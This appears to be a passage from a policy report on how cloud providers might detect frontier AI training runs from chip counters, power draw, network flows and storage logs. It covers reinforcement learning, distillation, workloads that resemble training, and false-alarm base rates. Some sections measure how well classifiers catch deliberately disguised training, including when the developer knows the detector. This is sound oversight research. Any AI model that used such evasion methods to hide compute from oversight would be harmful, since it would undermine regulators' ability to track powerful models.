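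The energy argument is more useful for setting a minimum, because disguising a workload does not lower the roughly 36 gigawatt-hours that 10^26 operations take on H100 servers at full speed.

### Why number precision is a poor indicator

Developers often train a model in 16-bit arithmetic and then convert it to 8-bit or smaller numbers, a step called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. Recent NVIDIA chips count 16-bit and 8-bit matrix work separately, so a provider might treat 16-bit work as a rough sign of training and 8-bit work as a rough sign of inference.

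Numerical precision doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference, because many finished models still run in 16-bit and developers can do much of a training run in 8-bit. Counters for 16-bit and 8-bit operations help with compute accounting, but they don't show whether the weights changed.

Precision also distorts a related measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers use it in the "roofline" model of chip speed:

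highest speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100 can move about 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a program needs an intensity of about 295 operations per byte to use the chip fully. Training usually has fairly high intensity, but intensity doesn't reliably identify it, because a developer can double the intensity of the same calculation by halving the number of bytes per value.

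Rahman and Tajdari tested arithmetic intensity on an H100 with 286 non-training configurations chosen as difficult cases. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the range they had measured for training. Prompt processing in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, and image models entered the range when they processed more images at once. Text generation stayed outside it because it is limited by memory speed. A provider that relied on intensity alone would flag a lot of ordinary inference, so Rahman and Tajdari looked at how readings change over time.

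### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier over five rounds. In each round they wrote new disguises for training jobs, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and refitted it with the new examples. To estimate how it would handle a new kind of disguise, they left out one family of disguises at a time.

| Test | Share of disguised training detected |
|---|---|
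| Classifier fitted to ordinary workloads only | 0–100%, depending on the disguise |
| Unseen disguises on nodes with several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen disguises in the hardest case, where the developer knew how the classifier worked | 43–87% |
| Disguises included in the fitting data | 100% |

The high detection rate on multi-GPU nodes is the most relevant to frontier training, which always uses many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it partly to NVLink traffic, but none of their nine counters measures NVLink. The classifier can only have detected that traffic indirectly, through effects such as changes in utilization and power while the chips exchange data.

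They call the hardest case a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. A forum post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that this is the normal case, because rival governments would only accept a detector that both could inspect, so the developer would always know how it worked. This is a good objection for treaties, but a cloud provider does not have to show its classifier to customers. The hardest case is therefore less likely to apply to cloud providers, although employees or a security breach could reveal the classifier. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of measurements secret and random.

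Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training would be too expensive at frontier scale. The forum post replies that cost deters a company but not someone with other motives, who "can pay and they can wait", and calls for a standard measure of that cost.

Some disguises are easier to detect outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari checked the GPU's power readings against a smart plug. The rest of the computer used 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific workloads, but 180–230 watts during four families of disguise that kept the CPU busy. The GPU counters did not register this extra work, but a server's management chip or a rack meter might.

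### From the laboratory to a cloud

Each test ran on a single server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger jobs to be easier to recognize because training across many servers requires so much communication. Network records from large clusters support this, but nobody has yet shown it with these counters, and a single chip's readings don't directly show which other servers the chip is working with.

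The workloads also omit some of what a provider hosts. Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user inference serving, data processing and predictive analytics among the gaps. The lack of multi-user inference serving is serious because providers most need to distinguish large training runs from chatbots that serve thousands of users. The 3.06% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake such a chatbot for training.

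All nine GPU models are NVIDIA products released since 2020. A provider would have to collect new examples and fit a new classifier for Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips and AMD's GPUs.

The results also depend on trustworthy counters. Where the customer controls the operating system, Rahman and Tajdari would want a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a hardware signature on the data sent to the monitor, and a secure startup process for the monitoring software. Power meters like the one Kimpson tested avoid this problem because they don't depend on the customer's software. When nobody interferes, the GPU's own power readings appear accurate. In 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported matched about 0.97 watts at the wall.

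### WAVE and timed probes

Two other 2026 projects also measure GPU activity, but for different purposes. Xu and colleagues built WAVE, whose code is available as sept-usc's *Wave*. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) presents checks for use when neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | WAVE | Monfared and colleagues |
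|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine basic counters, once a second | Detailed profiler counters for each kernel | Time taken to answer puzzles and memory checks |
| Cost | No measurable slowdown | 1200–5300% longer running time | Noticeable slowdown from puzzles, or a large block of reserved memory |
| Question answered | Is this GPU training a model? | Is the model as large or as small as the customer claims? | Is the GPU, or its memory, in use? |
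| Reported accuracy | 98.2% | 87–93% | None |

The WAVE cost and accuracy figures come from Rahman and Tajdari, who describe its task as identifying types of inference. But the published code checks claims about model size. The check works because a model's dimensions determine how many operations each matrix multiplication takes and how many bytes it loads. If a layer multiplies by a square matrix, doubling the layer's width quadruples the operations per token.

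To check a claim that a model has at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that would produce the same readings. If it finds none, the readings support the claim. The code includes tests of claims 25% below and 25% above the true size, using GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

WAVE could help settle a false alarm, although it does not detect training. A customer whose machines set off a training classifier could claim to be serving a model of a particular size and agree to profiling to check the claim. This would take only a few minutes because WAVE collects data on just two generated tokens.

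Monfared and colleagues instead have a remote computer send the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number and time the answer. They use three types of puzzle, each of which loads a different part of the chip:

- A search for an input whose hash falls below a target value, which takes many guesses in parallel.
- A long chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order.
- Large matrix multiplications that run on the tensor cores.

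A search takes longer to return an answer if another program is using the same part of the chip. Search times vary at random, so the checker averages many rounds and compares the average with a limit. In tests on an older GPU, a language model that occupied 9 GB of memory delayed the answers more than one that occupied 2 GB.

In the memory check, the checker places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory (60 GB in tests on an H100) and requests a hash that depends on it at unpredictable times. If the data has moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

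Rahman and Tajdari describe the work of Monfared and colleagues as detecting training, but Monfared and colleagues ran their checks alongside inference and report no test with a training job. They also set no alarm thresholds and give no error rates. A late answer to a check shows that something was using the chip or its memory, which a provider with trustworthy counters can already see.

The memory check barely slows other programs, but it leaves a customer with only about 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB. No provider could rent out chips with so little usable memory. The check would make more sense for accelerators that their owner has declared idle, to confirm that nobody is using them.

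## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and small runs as boundary cases

Even a perfect version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would label both the pre-training of a frontier model and a hospital's fine-tuning of a free model on its own records as "training". No single label would be correct for reinforcement learning, which alternates between inference and training. The classifier would also correctly label as inference a good deal of computing that developers do only to build the next model.

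### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Each step has the same forward pass, backward pass, all-reduce and update as pre-training, so chip counter readings look similar and a provider needs other evidence to tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari labeled fine-tuning as training when they built their classifier.

Scale and duration are the best signals for distinguishing fine-tuning from pre-training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which one server with eight H100s can do in under two days at 34% utilization. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 2,400 H100s for 90 days at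 the same utilization, so a job that occupies one server for a weekend can't be the pre-training of a large model.

A big job is harder to interpret, because some developers spend heavily on models that someone else pre-trained. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding-tool company continued pre-training an existing model and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The starting point was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, reinforcement learning for an earlier version, Composer 1.5, used more computing than its base model's pre-training. Cursor's cloud provider would have no record of the original pre-training.

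Storage logs may show that a job started from existing weights, since pre-training starts from random numbers and has no weights to load. A fine-tuning job on a 70-billion-weight model might first read 140 GB (two bytes per weight) and later write checkpoints of 840 GB (twelve bytes per weight, including the optimizer's running averages). A job restarting after a failure would read about as much as it writes. Comparing reads with writes fails if the job loads its dataset at the same time, as the servers in Lablup's cluster did, or if the developer freezes most of the weights and trains only a small add-on, which makes the checkpoints tiny. The comparison also can't show how much computing went into the existing weights, or who did it.

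The power cycle is a better indicator of a job's size than of its purpose. If 64 H100s fine-tune a model and each chip's draw dips by 210 watts, the total swing is 13 kilowatts, against 4.2 megawatts for 20,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues also included fine-tuning jobs in the buildings their detector should not flag, so it ignores small training cycles. A fine-tuning job large enough to dominate the building's power draw would presumably trigger it.

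Direct monitoring of the weights in memory would also not settle whether a workload is pre-training or fine-tuning, because both change the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such monitoring was less than three years away.

### The steps of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on language models, the training data comes from the model itself. *NgramRL* (2026) describes a common method, called GRPO, whose steps have three stages. A fourth follows when separate software or machines do the generating:

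1. The model writes several attempts at each problem. Developers call these rollouts, and large projects usually hand this stage to the same kind of software that serves chatbots.
2. A scoring program or a second model grades the attempts.
3. The training software updates the weights so that attempts scoring above their group's average become more likely.
4. The software copies the new weights to the machines that generate, and the next step begins.

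Several projects have published how long each stage takes. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured a math model and a code model. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) and *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed steps to speed them up. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the costs of a small model family. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) is a survey that adds two measurements.

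| Source | Setting | Share of step time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Math model and code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% and 84% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, costly second stage | 8 billion and 30 billion weights | 81% and 87% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* | Two training setups | 65–72% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7 billion weights, first 20 steps | 58–71% |
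| *Rollout Efficiency* | Short and long reasoning, first 60 steps | 49% and 58% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, cheap first stage | 8 billion and 30 billion weights | 37% and 23% |

Longer answers raise generation's share of training time, which passed 95% in *History Rhymes* when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. Software can lower that share. Speculative decoding, in which a lightweight predictor guesses several tokens and the model checks them together, cut generation from 100 to 57 seconds per step in one setup tested in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts*, while the update stayed at about 31 seconds. A provider therefore can't expect a fixed ratio between generation and updates.

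These figures are shares of time, and most come from models far smaller than frontier models. If a developer used separate chips for generating and updating, 100 seconds of generating for every 31 of updating would mean roughly three generating chips per updating chip to keep both groups busy.

### What a provider would observe

Suppose a customer runs reinforcement learning on 4,000 accelerators, using 3,000 to generate outputs and 1,000 to update a model with 70 billion weights. The generating chips look like chips serving a chatbot. Memory speed limits them, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes, so their tensor activity should be modest. The updating chips look like an ordinary training job. A provider that judged each group separately would report a mid-sized training run beside a larger inference service.

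The link between the groups is visible on the network. After each update, every copy of the model needs the new weights, about 140 GB in 16-bit numbers. With one copy on each eight-chip server, the 3,000 generating chips hold 375 copies, so these servers receive about 52 TB in every step unless the developer compresses the weights. A chatbot operator also loads new weights, but only occasionally, not every few minutes. If the same chips alternate between generating and training, much of this copying may stay inside the servers, where the switches don't record it.

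Power draw also follows a slow, recognizable pattern. All the chips doing generation start together, then go idle as they finish. In *EfficientRollout*'s test of an 8-billion-weight model, half the requests finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. The cycle is longer with larger models. *SortedRL* reports a generation phase of 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion weights.

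A cycle this long is far too slow for the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built, which looks for rhythms of roughly one per second, but a one-minute power log could easily show it. Ordinary logs are nearly useless for finding individual pre-training steps, but they may therefore be good enough to detect reinforcement learning, at least when the whole group waits for its slowest member. The pattern would be less clear if developers let generation continue during the update.

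Classifiers that take a majority vote over many short windows would probably get these jobs wrong. In the costly stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical step of the larger model took 889 seconds, including 770 seconds of generation. About 26 of every 30 half-minute windows would look like inference, so a majority vote would label the job as inference even though it updated the weights four times an hour. A provider would do better to treat regular alternation between inference and training as its own category.

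Managed platforms can identify workloads more easily because they know which service each job uses and don't have to infer it from power or traffic. For example, the Moonshot statement says that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a company that hosts both reinforcement learning and inference.

Reinforcement learning also complicates compute accounting, because its chips do less arithmetic per hour than in pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% of peak speed for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1–10% for the latter. At 5–20%, 20,000 H100s running reinforcement learning for 90 days would perform between 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. The 34% assumption used for pre-training gives 5 × 10^25. Since even the published assumptions disagree, measured tensor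 activity is much more useful here than any standard figure for U.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use finished models to write training material for new ones, and producing that material involves only inference. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains. Other synthetic data includes rewritten web pages, invented problems and worked solutions.

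The amount can be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight that the teacher uses, and training on it takes about six per weight of the student. With T weights in the teacher and S in the student,

operations to generate / operations to train = 2T / 6S = T / 3S

A teacher model more than three times the student's size uses more operations to generate training text than the student uses in one pass of training on it. A dense teacher with 400 billion weights would need 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, and a 70-billion-weight student would need about 4 × 10^23 to train on them. Any outputs that are discarded add to the teacher's total.

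To the provider, producing training text looks like any other offline use of a model. Chips generate text around the clock with few outside connections, and a trillion tokens fill only about 4 TB of storage. The provider can't tell from its readings whether the text is training data or, say, summaries of a bank's archive. It could link the text to training only if a later training job read the same files, and the customer may run that job elsewhere.

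If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's provider does not host the teacher's inference. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, or roughly 100 GB of text. This is less than a tenth of one checkpoint in Lablup's cluster, so no provider would notice the download.

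Accounting rules differ on how much of this to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would include data curation and the teacher models used for distillation, and argues that counting only the final training run would let developers leave out large parts of their work. It would exclude open resources, so a developer building on an open model presumably would not have to count that model's pre-training.

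Hardware counts have the same difficulty because a cluster can only measure its own work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes logging the amount and a hash of any outside data that enters a cluster, so that an inspector could later ask where the data came from. The log for a million sources would take up only about 30 MB, but tracing the sources would take much more effort.

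Final training runs are a small part of the computing that developers buy. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so using its providers' invoices to estimate spending on its final runs would overstate it more than fourfold. The estimates have wide error margins, and the shares of computing operations could differ from the shares of spending.

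### What this does to size thresholds

Thresholds based on the number of operations rest on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing to train. GPT-5 is the best-known exception. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates from public information that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor and still got better results on many useful tasks. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain.

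According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much computing on pre-training as on everything after it. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million and $2 million. If the number of operations fell in the same proportion, a model that used to take 2 × 10^26 operations to train would take about 2.2 × 10^25, which is below the US threshold but above the EU one.

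Analysts disagree about how long this will last. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computing than GPT-4.5, because one estimate had the computing used after pre-training growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began with 1% of the computing used in pre-training would match it after eight months, and the gains available from little computing would run out. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that more reinforcement learning was still producing major gains. Epoch AI wrote in February that data on how reinforcement learning scales was limited. The newest evidence, McCandlish's account of Anthropic's models, suggests that runs below the US threshold can still produce frontier models, but it comes from only one developer.

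Capability can also rise after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A provider would see only more inference.

Some small runs mattered to regulators from the start. The 2023 US order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, according to Tech Policy Press. At 34% utilization, that is about 83,000 H100-hours, or eight servers for 54 days. Many ordinary customers rent that much, and chip and power readings don't show whether a dataset contains biological sequences or ordinary text, so the provider would have to ask the customer.

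In the 2025 paper *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, Moon and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, found that providers watching only operation counts may miss capable AI models. Their game-theoretic model assumes that both sides know their interests and consistently choose the best action given what they expect the other to do. The results depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, so the paper doesn't provide a measured detection rate.

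The finding holds even if no one is trying to avoid detection, because the smaller run in Epoch AI's illustration costs about a ninth as much, and a developer with nothing to hide would choose it too. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND framework, reaches a related result from costs alone. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper, and the number of actors with a reason to acquire it keeps growing. A provider with a fixed threshold would then review a shrinking share of the customers able to build such a model.

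## Ordinary large workloads that look like frontier training

Some customers with no connection to frontier AI also rent thousands of accelerators, join them with a fast network and keep them busy for weeks. Their workloads resemble a large training run on some measurements but not others, so a provider that relies on a single signal will flag some of these customers by mistake.

| Workload | Why it can look like frontier training | Measurement that helps most |
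|---|---|---|
| Weather, physics and molecular simulation | Many chips exchange data at every step | Chip activity by number format |
| Large chatbot services | Very large scale and high utilization | Which servers exchange data, and in which direction |
| Batch inference | Steady load, few outside connections, sometimes a regular power cycle | Checkpoint writes, or a fast power probe |
| Recommendation and video models | The customer really is training | Total operations, and data read from storage |
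| Rendering and video processing | Many busy GPUs and little internet traffic | Traffic between servers |
| Hardware acceptance tests | Full load on every chip, sometimes with real training steps | Who started the job and how long it ran |
| Reserved but idle machines | A large order and a large bill | Utilization or power draw |

### Simulations

A weather model divides the atmosphere into small cells and assigns each accelerator a region. The accelerators calculate how the air in their regions changes over a few seconds, exchange boundary values with their neighbors, and repeat. Like training, the job alternates computation with communication on machines that start and stop together.

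*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen et al., 2025) describes running the climate model ICON on 20,480 GPUs of JUPITER, a German supercomputer. The GPUs are of the H100's generation, so that many rented for 90 days could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above the US threshold of 10^26. The Huawei Cloud method for finding jobs from network flows would probably report the climate run as one very large training run, because it treats GPUs working together as training.

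A provider could also misread storage records. Simulations, like training runs, save their state so that they can restart after a failure, and Klocke and colleagues put the state of a simulation this detailed at about 8 TiB. A provider that assumed 12 bytes per weight, as in a typical training checkpoint, would mistake this for the checkpoint of an AI model with about 730 billion weights.

The number format is a much better guide. Many simulations, including ICON, use 64-bit arithmetic because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, while AI developers use 16 bits or fewer. An H100 can perform at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit operations. If the counters showed that a customer with 20,000 H100s did only 64-bit work for 90 days, the customer could have performed at most about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold.

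Heim and colleagues expected counters for each number format to separate AI from most scientific computing. Perlmutter, a US government research supercomputer, already collects them. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied a month of Perlmutter's readings, taken every ten seconds. They estimated each job's speed from these counters with the method a provider would use for compute accounting.

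The most common GPU program on Perlmutter that month was VASP, which calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. It made up at least 20.2% of the GPU jobs, according to *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026). The study's 32,322 VASP jobs used about 5,480 node-hours, an average of roughly ten minutes per job on one four-GPU server. Jobs this small would not make a provider's list of possible frontier runs, even if their readings resembled those of training.

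Number format does not always distinguish a simulation from AI training. Some simulations use 32-bit arithmetic, and the tensor cores of recent data center chips can multiply 64-bit matrices, so tensor activity alone does not prove that a workload is AI. A provider that cannot read the counters for number format and tensor activity has to rely on power and network readings, which are less useful for telling the two apart.

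A simulation's power rhythm may or may not resemble that of training. ICON's atmosphere and ocean exchange data every ten simulated minutes, which on JUPITER meant about 0.25 times per second. That is slightly below the range that Kimpson and colleagues' power tracker searches, 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. A coarser version of ICON ran over five times faster, so with the same interval it would exchange data about 1.3 times per second, within that range. But the GPUs may not pause at each exchange, because the ocean model runs on the CPUs at the same time.

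Published classifiers have had little exposure to such programs. The 25 non-AI workloads that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded include an idle chip and short loops of single operations, such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying a sparse matrix. Rahman and Tajdari ran 65 scientific computing jobs, including simulations of bodies attracting one another, but none used more than one server. The error rates from these studies are therefore weak evidence of how often a classifier would mislabel a climate model running on thousands of GPUs.

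### Inference with a regular cycle

Large chatbot services are the most important look-alike because they can use as many accelerators as a frontier training run. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 to serve Claude users, for example, would meet any size threshold for flagging frontier training. Providers can usually distinguish such a service from training by checking network flow records for which servers exchange data and in which direction.

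Batch inference lacks the daily cycle of user requests that is a chatbot's most recognizable feature. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation of a model, or a group of servers under constant load that only processes prompts, may repeat its calculations in a regular cycle. To test power-based detection, they simulated inference whose load rose and fell by 50% about 0.9 times per second. Three classifiers labeled every trace as training, even though each had an alarm threshold that only 1% of ordinary inference traces exceeded.

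They tested four other loads that did not train a model:

- a program that ran complete training steps but discarded every update
- a program that calculated gradients and never used them
- a non-AI program with a cycle shaped like training
- a power controller that switched between high and low power 0.4 times per second

All three classifiers labeled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to non-training workloads like those used to calibrate the detector. If a building normally runs a load with a training-like rhythm, the detector may raise an alarm almost all the time.

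Some of these rhythms come from the equipment. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, caused by the card's power management, whenever the load was changing. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the cards' controllers are not synchronized and the variations mostly cancel. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known false signals for each facility, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. A detector that ignored the listed frequencies would miss a real training run at one of them, so a provider should treat a match as a reason to check other readings.

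A fast probe on a chip's supply cable can distinguish prompt processing from training. The only inference Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was prompt processing, so their classifier's 97% accuracy applies to this case. Probes would be too expensive to put on every accelerator, but a provider could put a few on the machines of a customer whose status was in doubt. Regular checkpoint writes would also point to training and are cheaper to check for.

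### Recommendation and video models

Some large customers train models that frontier AI rules were not written for. Online stores and social networks train recommendation models to predict what each user will click on, and video companies train models that generate clips. A classifier that labels these jobs as training is correct, so a better classifier would still flag them.

Meta has described recommendation models with up to 12 trillion weights, more than most language models have. Nearly all the weights are in lookup tables with entries for users, products or pages, and each training example uses only a few entries. A provider that estimated the amount of computation from memory use or checkpoint size would therefore greatly overestimate it. Tensor activity gives a better estimate because it measures arithmetic, and these models do relatively little arithmetic per weight.

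Video models use much more arithmetic. Meta trained its Movie Gen models on up to 6,144 H100s. If all of them had run at full speed for 90 days, they would have performed about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, below the US threshold but well above the EU's 10^25. Storage traffic could give the provider a further clue, because video takes up far more space than text. A million hours of video at one megabit per second is 450 TB, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 TB. But developers often compress clips before training, which would shrink the difference.

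A cloud provider can't tell from storage volume whether the law covers a model. The EU threshold applies to general-purpose models, and a system that only recommends products isn't one. The provider would have to ask the customer what the model does.

### Rendering, tests and idle machines

Rendering turns a three-dimensional scene into images. Each frame of a film is a separate task, so a studio can keep a thousand GPUs busy with little data passing between them. Flow records showing no traffic between servers would rule out one large training run. The type of chip ordered also helps distinguish rendering from training, because the H100 lacks the ray-tracing units that speed up rendering, which gives studios good reason to rent other chips. Rahman and Tajdari's data include 36 runs of rendering or video processing, using programs such as Blender and FFmpeg.

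Before accepting a new cluster, operators and customers run tests that load every chip and network link. Some tests train a model for a short time. The Japanese cloud company SAKURA internet tested its cluster by training a model the size of GPT-3 on 256 GPUs. Power and network readings from such a test would look like training because the machines are training a model.

Providers can best recognize a test by its duration and the account that started it. At full speed, 20,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in a day, so a one-day test cannot reach even the EU threshold. Cankur and colleagues excluded jobs from staff accounts because many were maintenance, testing or debugging. A provider could do the same for its own tests, but it should not ignore a customer's month-long job just because the customer calls it a benchmark.

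Idle machines look suspicious only in billing records, because utilization or power readings quickly show that they are idle. Perlmutter assigns all four GPUs in a server to a job even if the user asked for one, and Cankur and colleagues had to remove jobs with average GPU utilization below 1%. The provider should still include idle time in a customer's normal readings. When Kimpson left it out of his power monitor's reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

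### How many flags would be right

Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and uses the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built. For a simple start, assume that none of the other jobs is training and that the classifier's error rates for 30-second windows also hold for whole jobs. It catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work, so the expected numbers are

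correct flags = 0.989 × 10 ≈ 9.9
wrong flags = 0.0306 × 9,990 ≈ 306

The provider would have to investigate about 316 jobs, and only about 3% of them would be frontier runs. Frontier runs are so rare that a small false-positive rate on other jobs produces far more flags than the runs themselves. The same problem affects any detector of a rare activity, including cryptocurrency mining.

The real result would be worse because many ordinary customers train small models. If 3,000 of the other jobs were small training runs, the classifier would correctly label almost all of them as training. It would then flag about 3,200 jobs, and only 0.3% of those jobs would be frontier runs.

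Checking each job's size first removes most of this work. Cankur and colleagues found that 85% of 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter used a single four-GPU server. In SAKURA internet's published records, only 3.3% of jobs used 17 or more servers. The table applies those shares to the 10,000 jobs and adds a stricter filter that keeps only the 100 largest. It assumes all 10 frontier runs pass each filter and, again, that no other job is training.

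| Jobs the provider checks | Jobs flagged | Share of flags that are frontier runs | Same share if the classifier wrongly flags ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 316 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,500 on more than one server | 55 | 18% | 2% |
| 330 on 17 or more servers | 20 | 50% | 9% |
| The 100 largest | 13 | 78% | 26% |

The last column matters because filtering by size removes the easy cases, such as a student's notebook. The remaining jobs, which include climate models, large chatbots and video training, look more like frontier training. A false-positive rate measured on small laboratory jobs is therefore probably too low for this group. Nobody has published a rate for large production workloads, so a provider would have to measure it on its own customers' jobs.

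Perlmutter is also an imperfect guide to a commercial cloud. It limits jobs to 48 hours, and even all 7,168 of its GPUs could perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in that time, so every job was too small to reach either threshold. A cloud company with several AI developers as customers would have a larger share of big jobs.

The filter should depend on the legal threshold. A customer needs at least 13,000 H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic to reach the US threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but only 1,300 to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. A provider checking for the EU threshold would have to keep Movie Gen on its list, but could drop it if checking only for the US one. Before applying either filter, the provider has to combine the separate job records of each run.

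### Declarations and follow-up

A customer can often resolve the question faster than a classifier can. Heim and colleagues propose a process that combines the customer's own account with automatic checks:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. Most providers specialize, so the list may be short.
2. It runs known workloads on those configurations and records the readings. Providers with similar hardware could share their recordings.
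3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds or fit a classifier, and tests the result.
4. When a customer requests or uses one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for.
5. It checks the answer automatically against the readings.
6. It investigates further when the classifier is uncertain.

The declaration helps the provider choose which measurement to check. If a customer declares a weather simulation, the provider can ask for its 64-bit activity. If the customer declares a chatbot, the provider can check whether thousands of servers are exchanging gradients. Without a declaration, the provider would have to consider every explanation for the same power reading.

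Suppose 8 of the 10 frontier developers in the example declare their training openly, leaving 2 undeclared runs among the other 92 large jobs. The classifier would then raise about five flags instead of 13, and two of the five would be correct. The share of correct flags falls from 78% to about 42% because the provider no longer counts the runs it already knows about. But it has fewer cases to investigate, each involving a customer whose readings don't match its declaration.

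Declarations have to be complete. Kimpson describes a case in which the customer declares text generation, prompt processing and idle time, but the inspectors record only text generation. The monitor will then treat the other two as suspicious, even though nobody is cheating. In Kimpson's test, leaving prompt processing out of the recordings made the monitor flag every window of it. A provider should therefore ask about maintenance, tests and occasional jobs as well as the main workload, and let customers update the declaration when their work changes.

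To follow up, the provider can first check records it already holds, such as flow records or storage logs. Combining two signals helps only if they fail for different reasons. A climate model could trigger false alarms in both a power detector and a network detector, because the same exchange of data between chips causes both signals. Measuring how much of the chips' activity uses each number format would be a more useful second check. If the provider is still unsure, it can ask the customer for chip counters, a short profiling session or a signed record of the software running.

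### Choosing the alarm level

Lowering the probability at which a classifier raises a flag catches more runs but also produces more wrong flags. The best level depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a flagged job really is an undeclared frontier run, W is the cost of a wrong flag and M is the cost of missing a run, a flag is worth raising when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

In the example with 10,000 unfiltered jobs, there are about 31 wrong flags for every correct one, so flagging makes sense only if missing a frontier training run is at least 31 times as bad as a wrong flag. After the provider narrows the list to the 100 largest jobs, there are about 0.3 wrong flags for every correct one, so flagging makes sense even if a wrong flag is three times as bad as a missed run.

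The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the provider does next. An email asking a customer to explain a reading does little harm. At the original price of $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a mistaken suspension would waste about $41 million of computing capacity a day, not counting the effect on Claude's users. A wrong report to a regulator could damage the customer's reputation and reveal confidential business plans, and the provider could lose the customer or face a claim for breach of contract. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

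The harm from a missed run is harder to estimate. A regulator might not learn about a powerful model until its developer released it, too late to ask for safety tests first. If the model turned out to be harmless, the only consequence would be a missing report, but if it could help someone carry out a serious attack, the harm could be far greater than any commercial cost to the provider.

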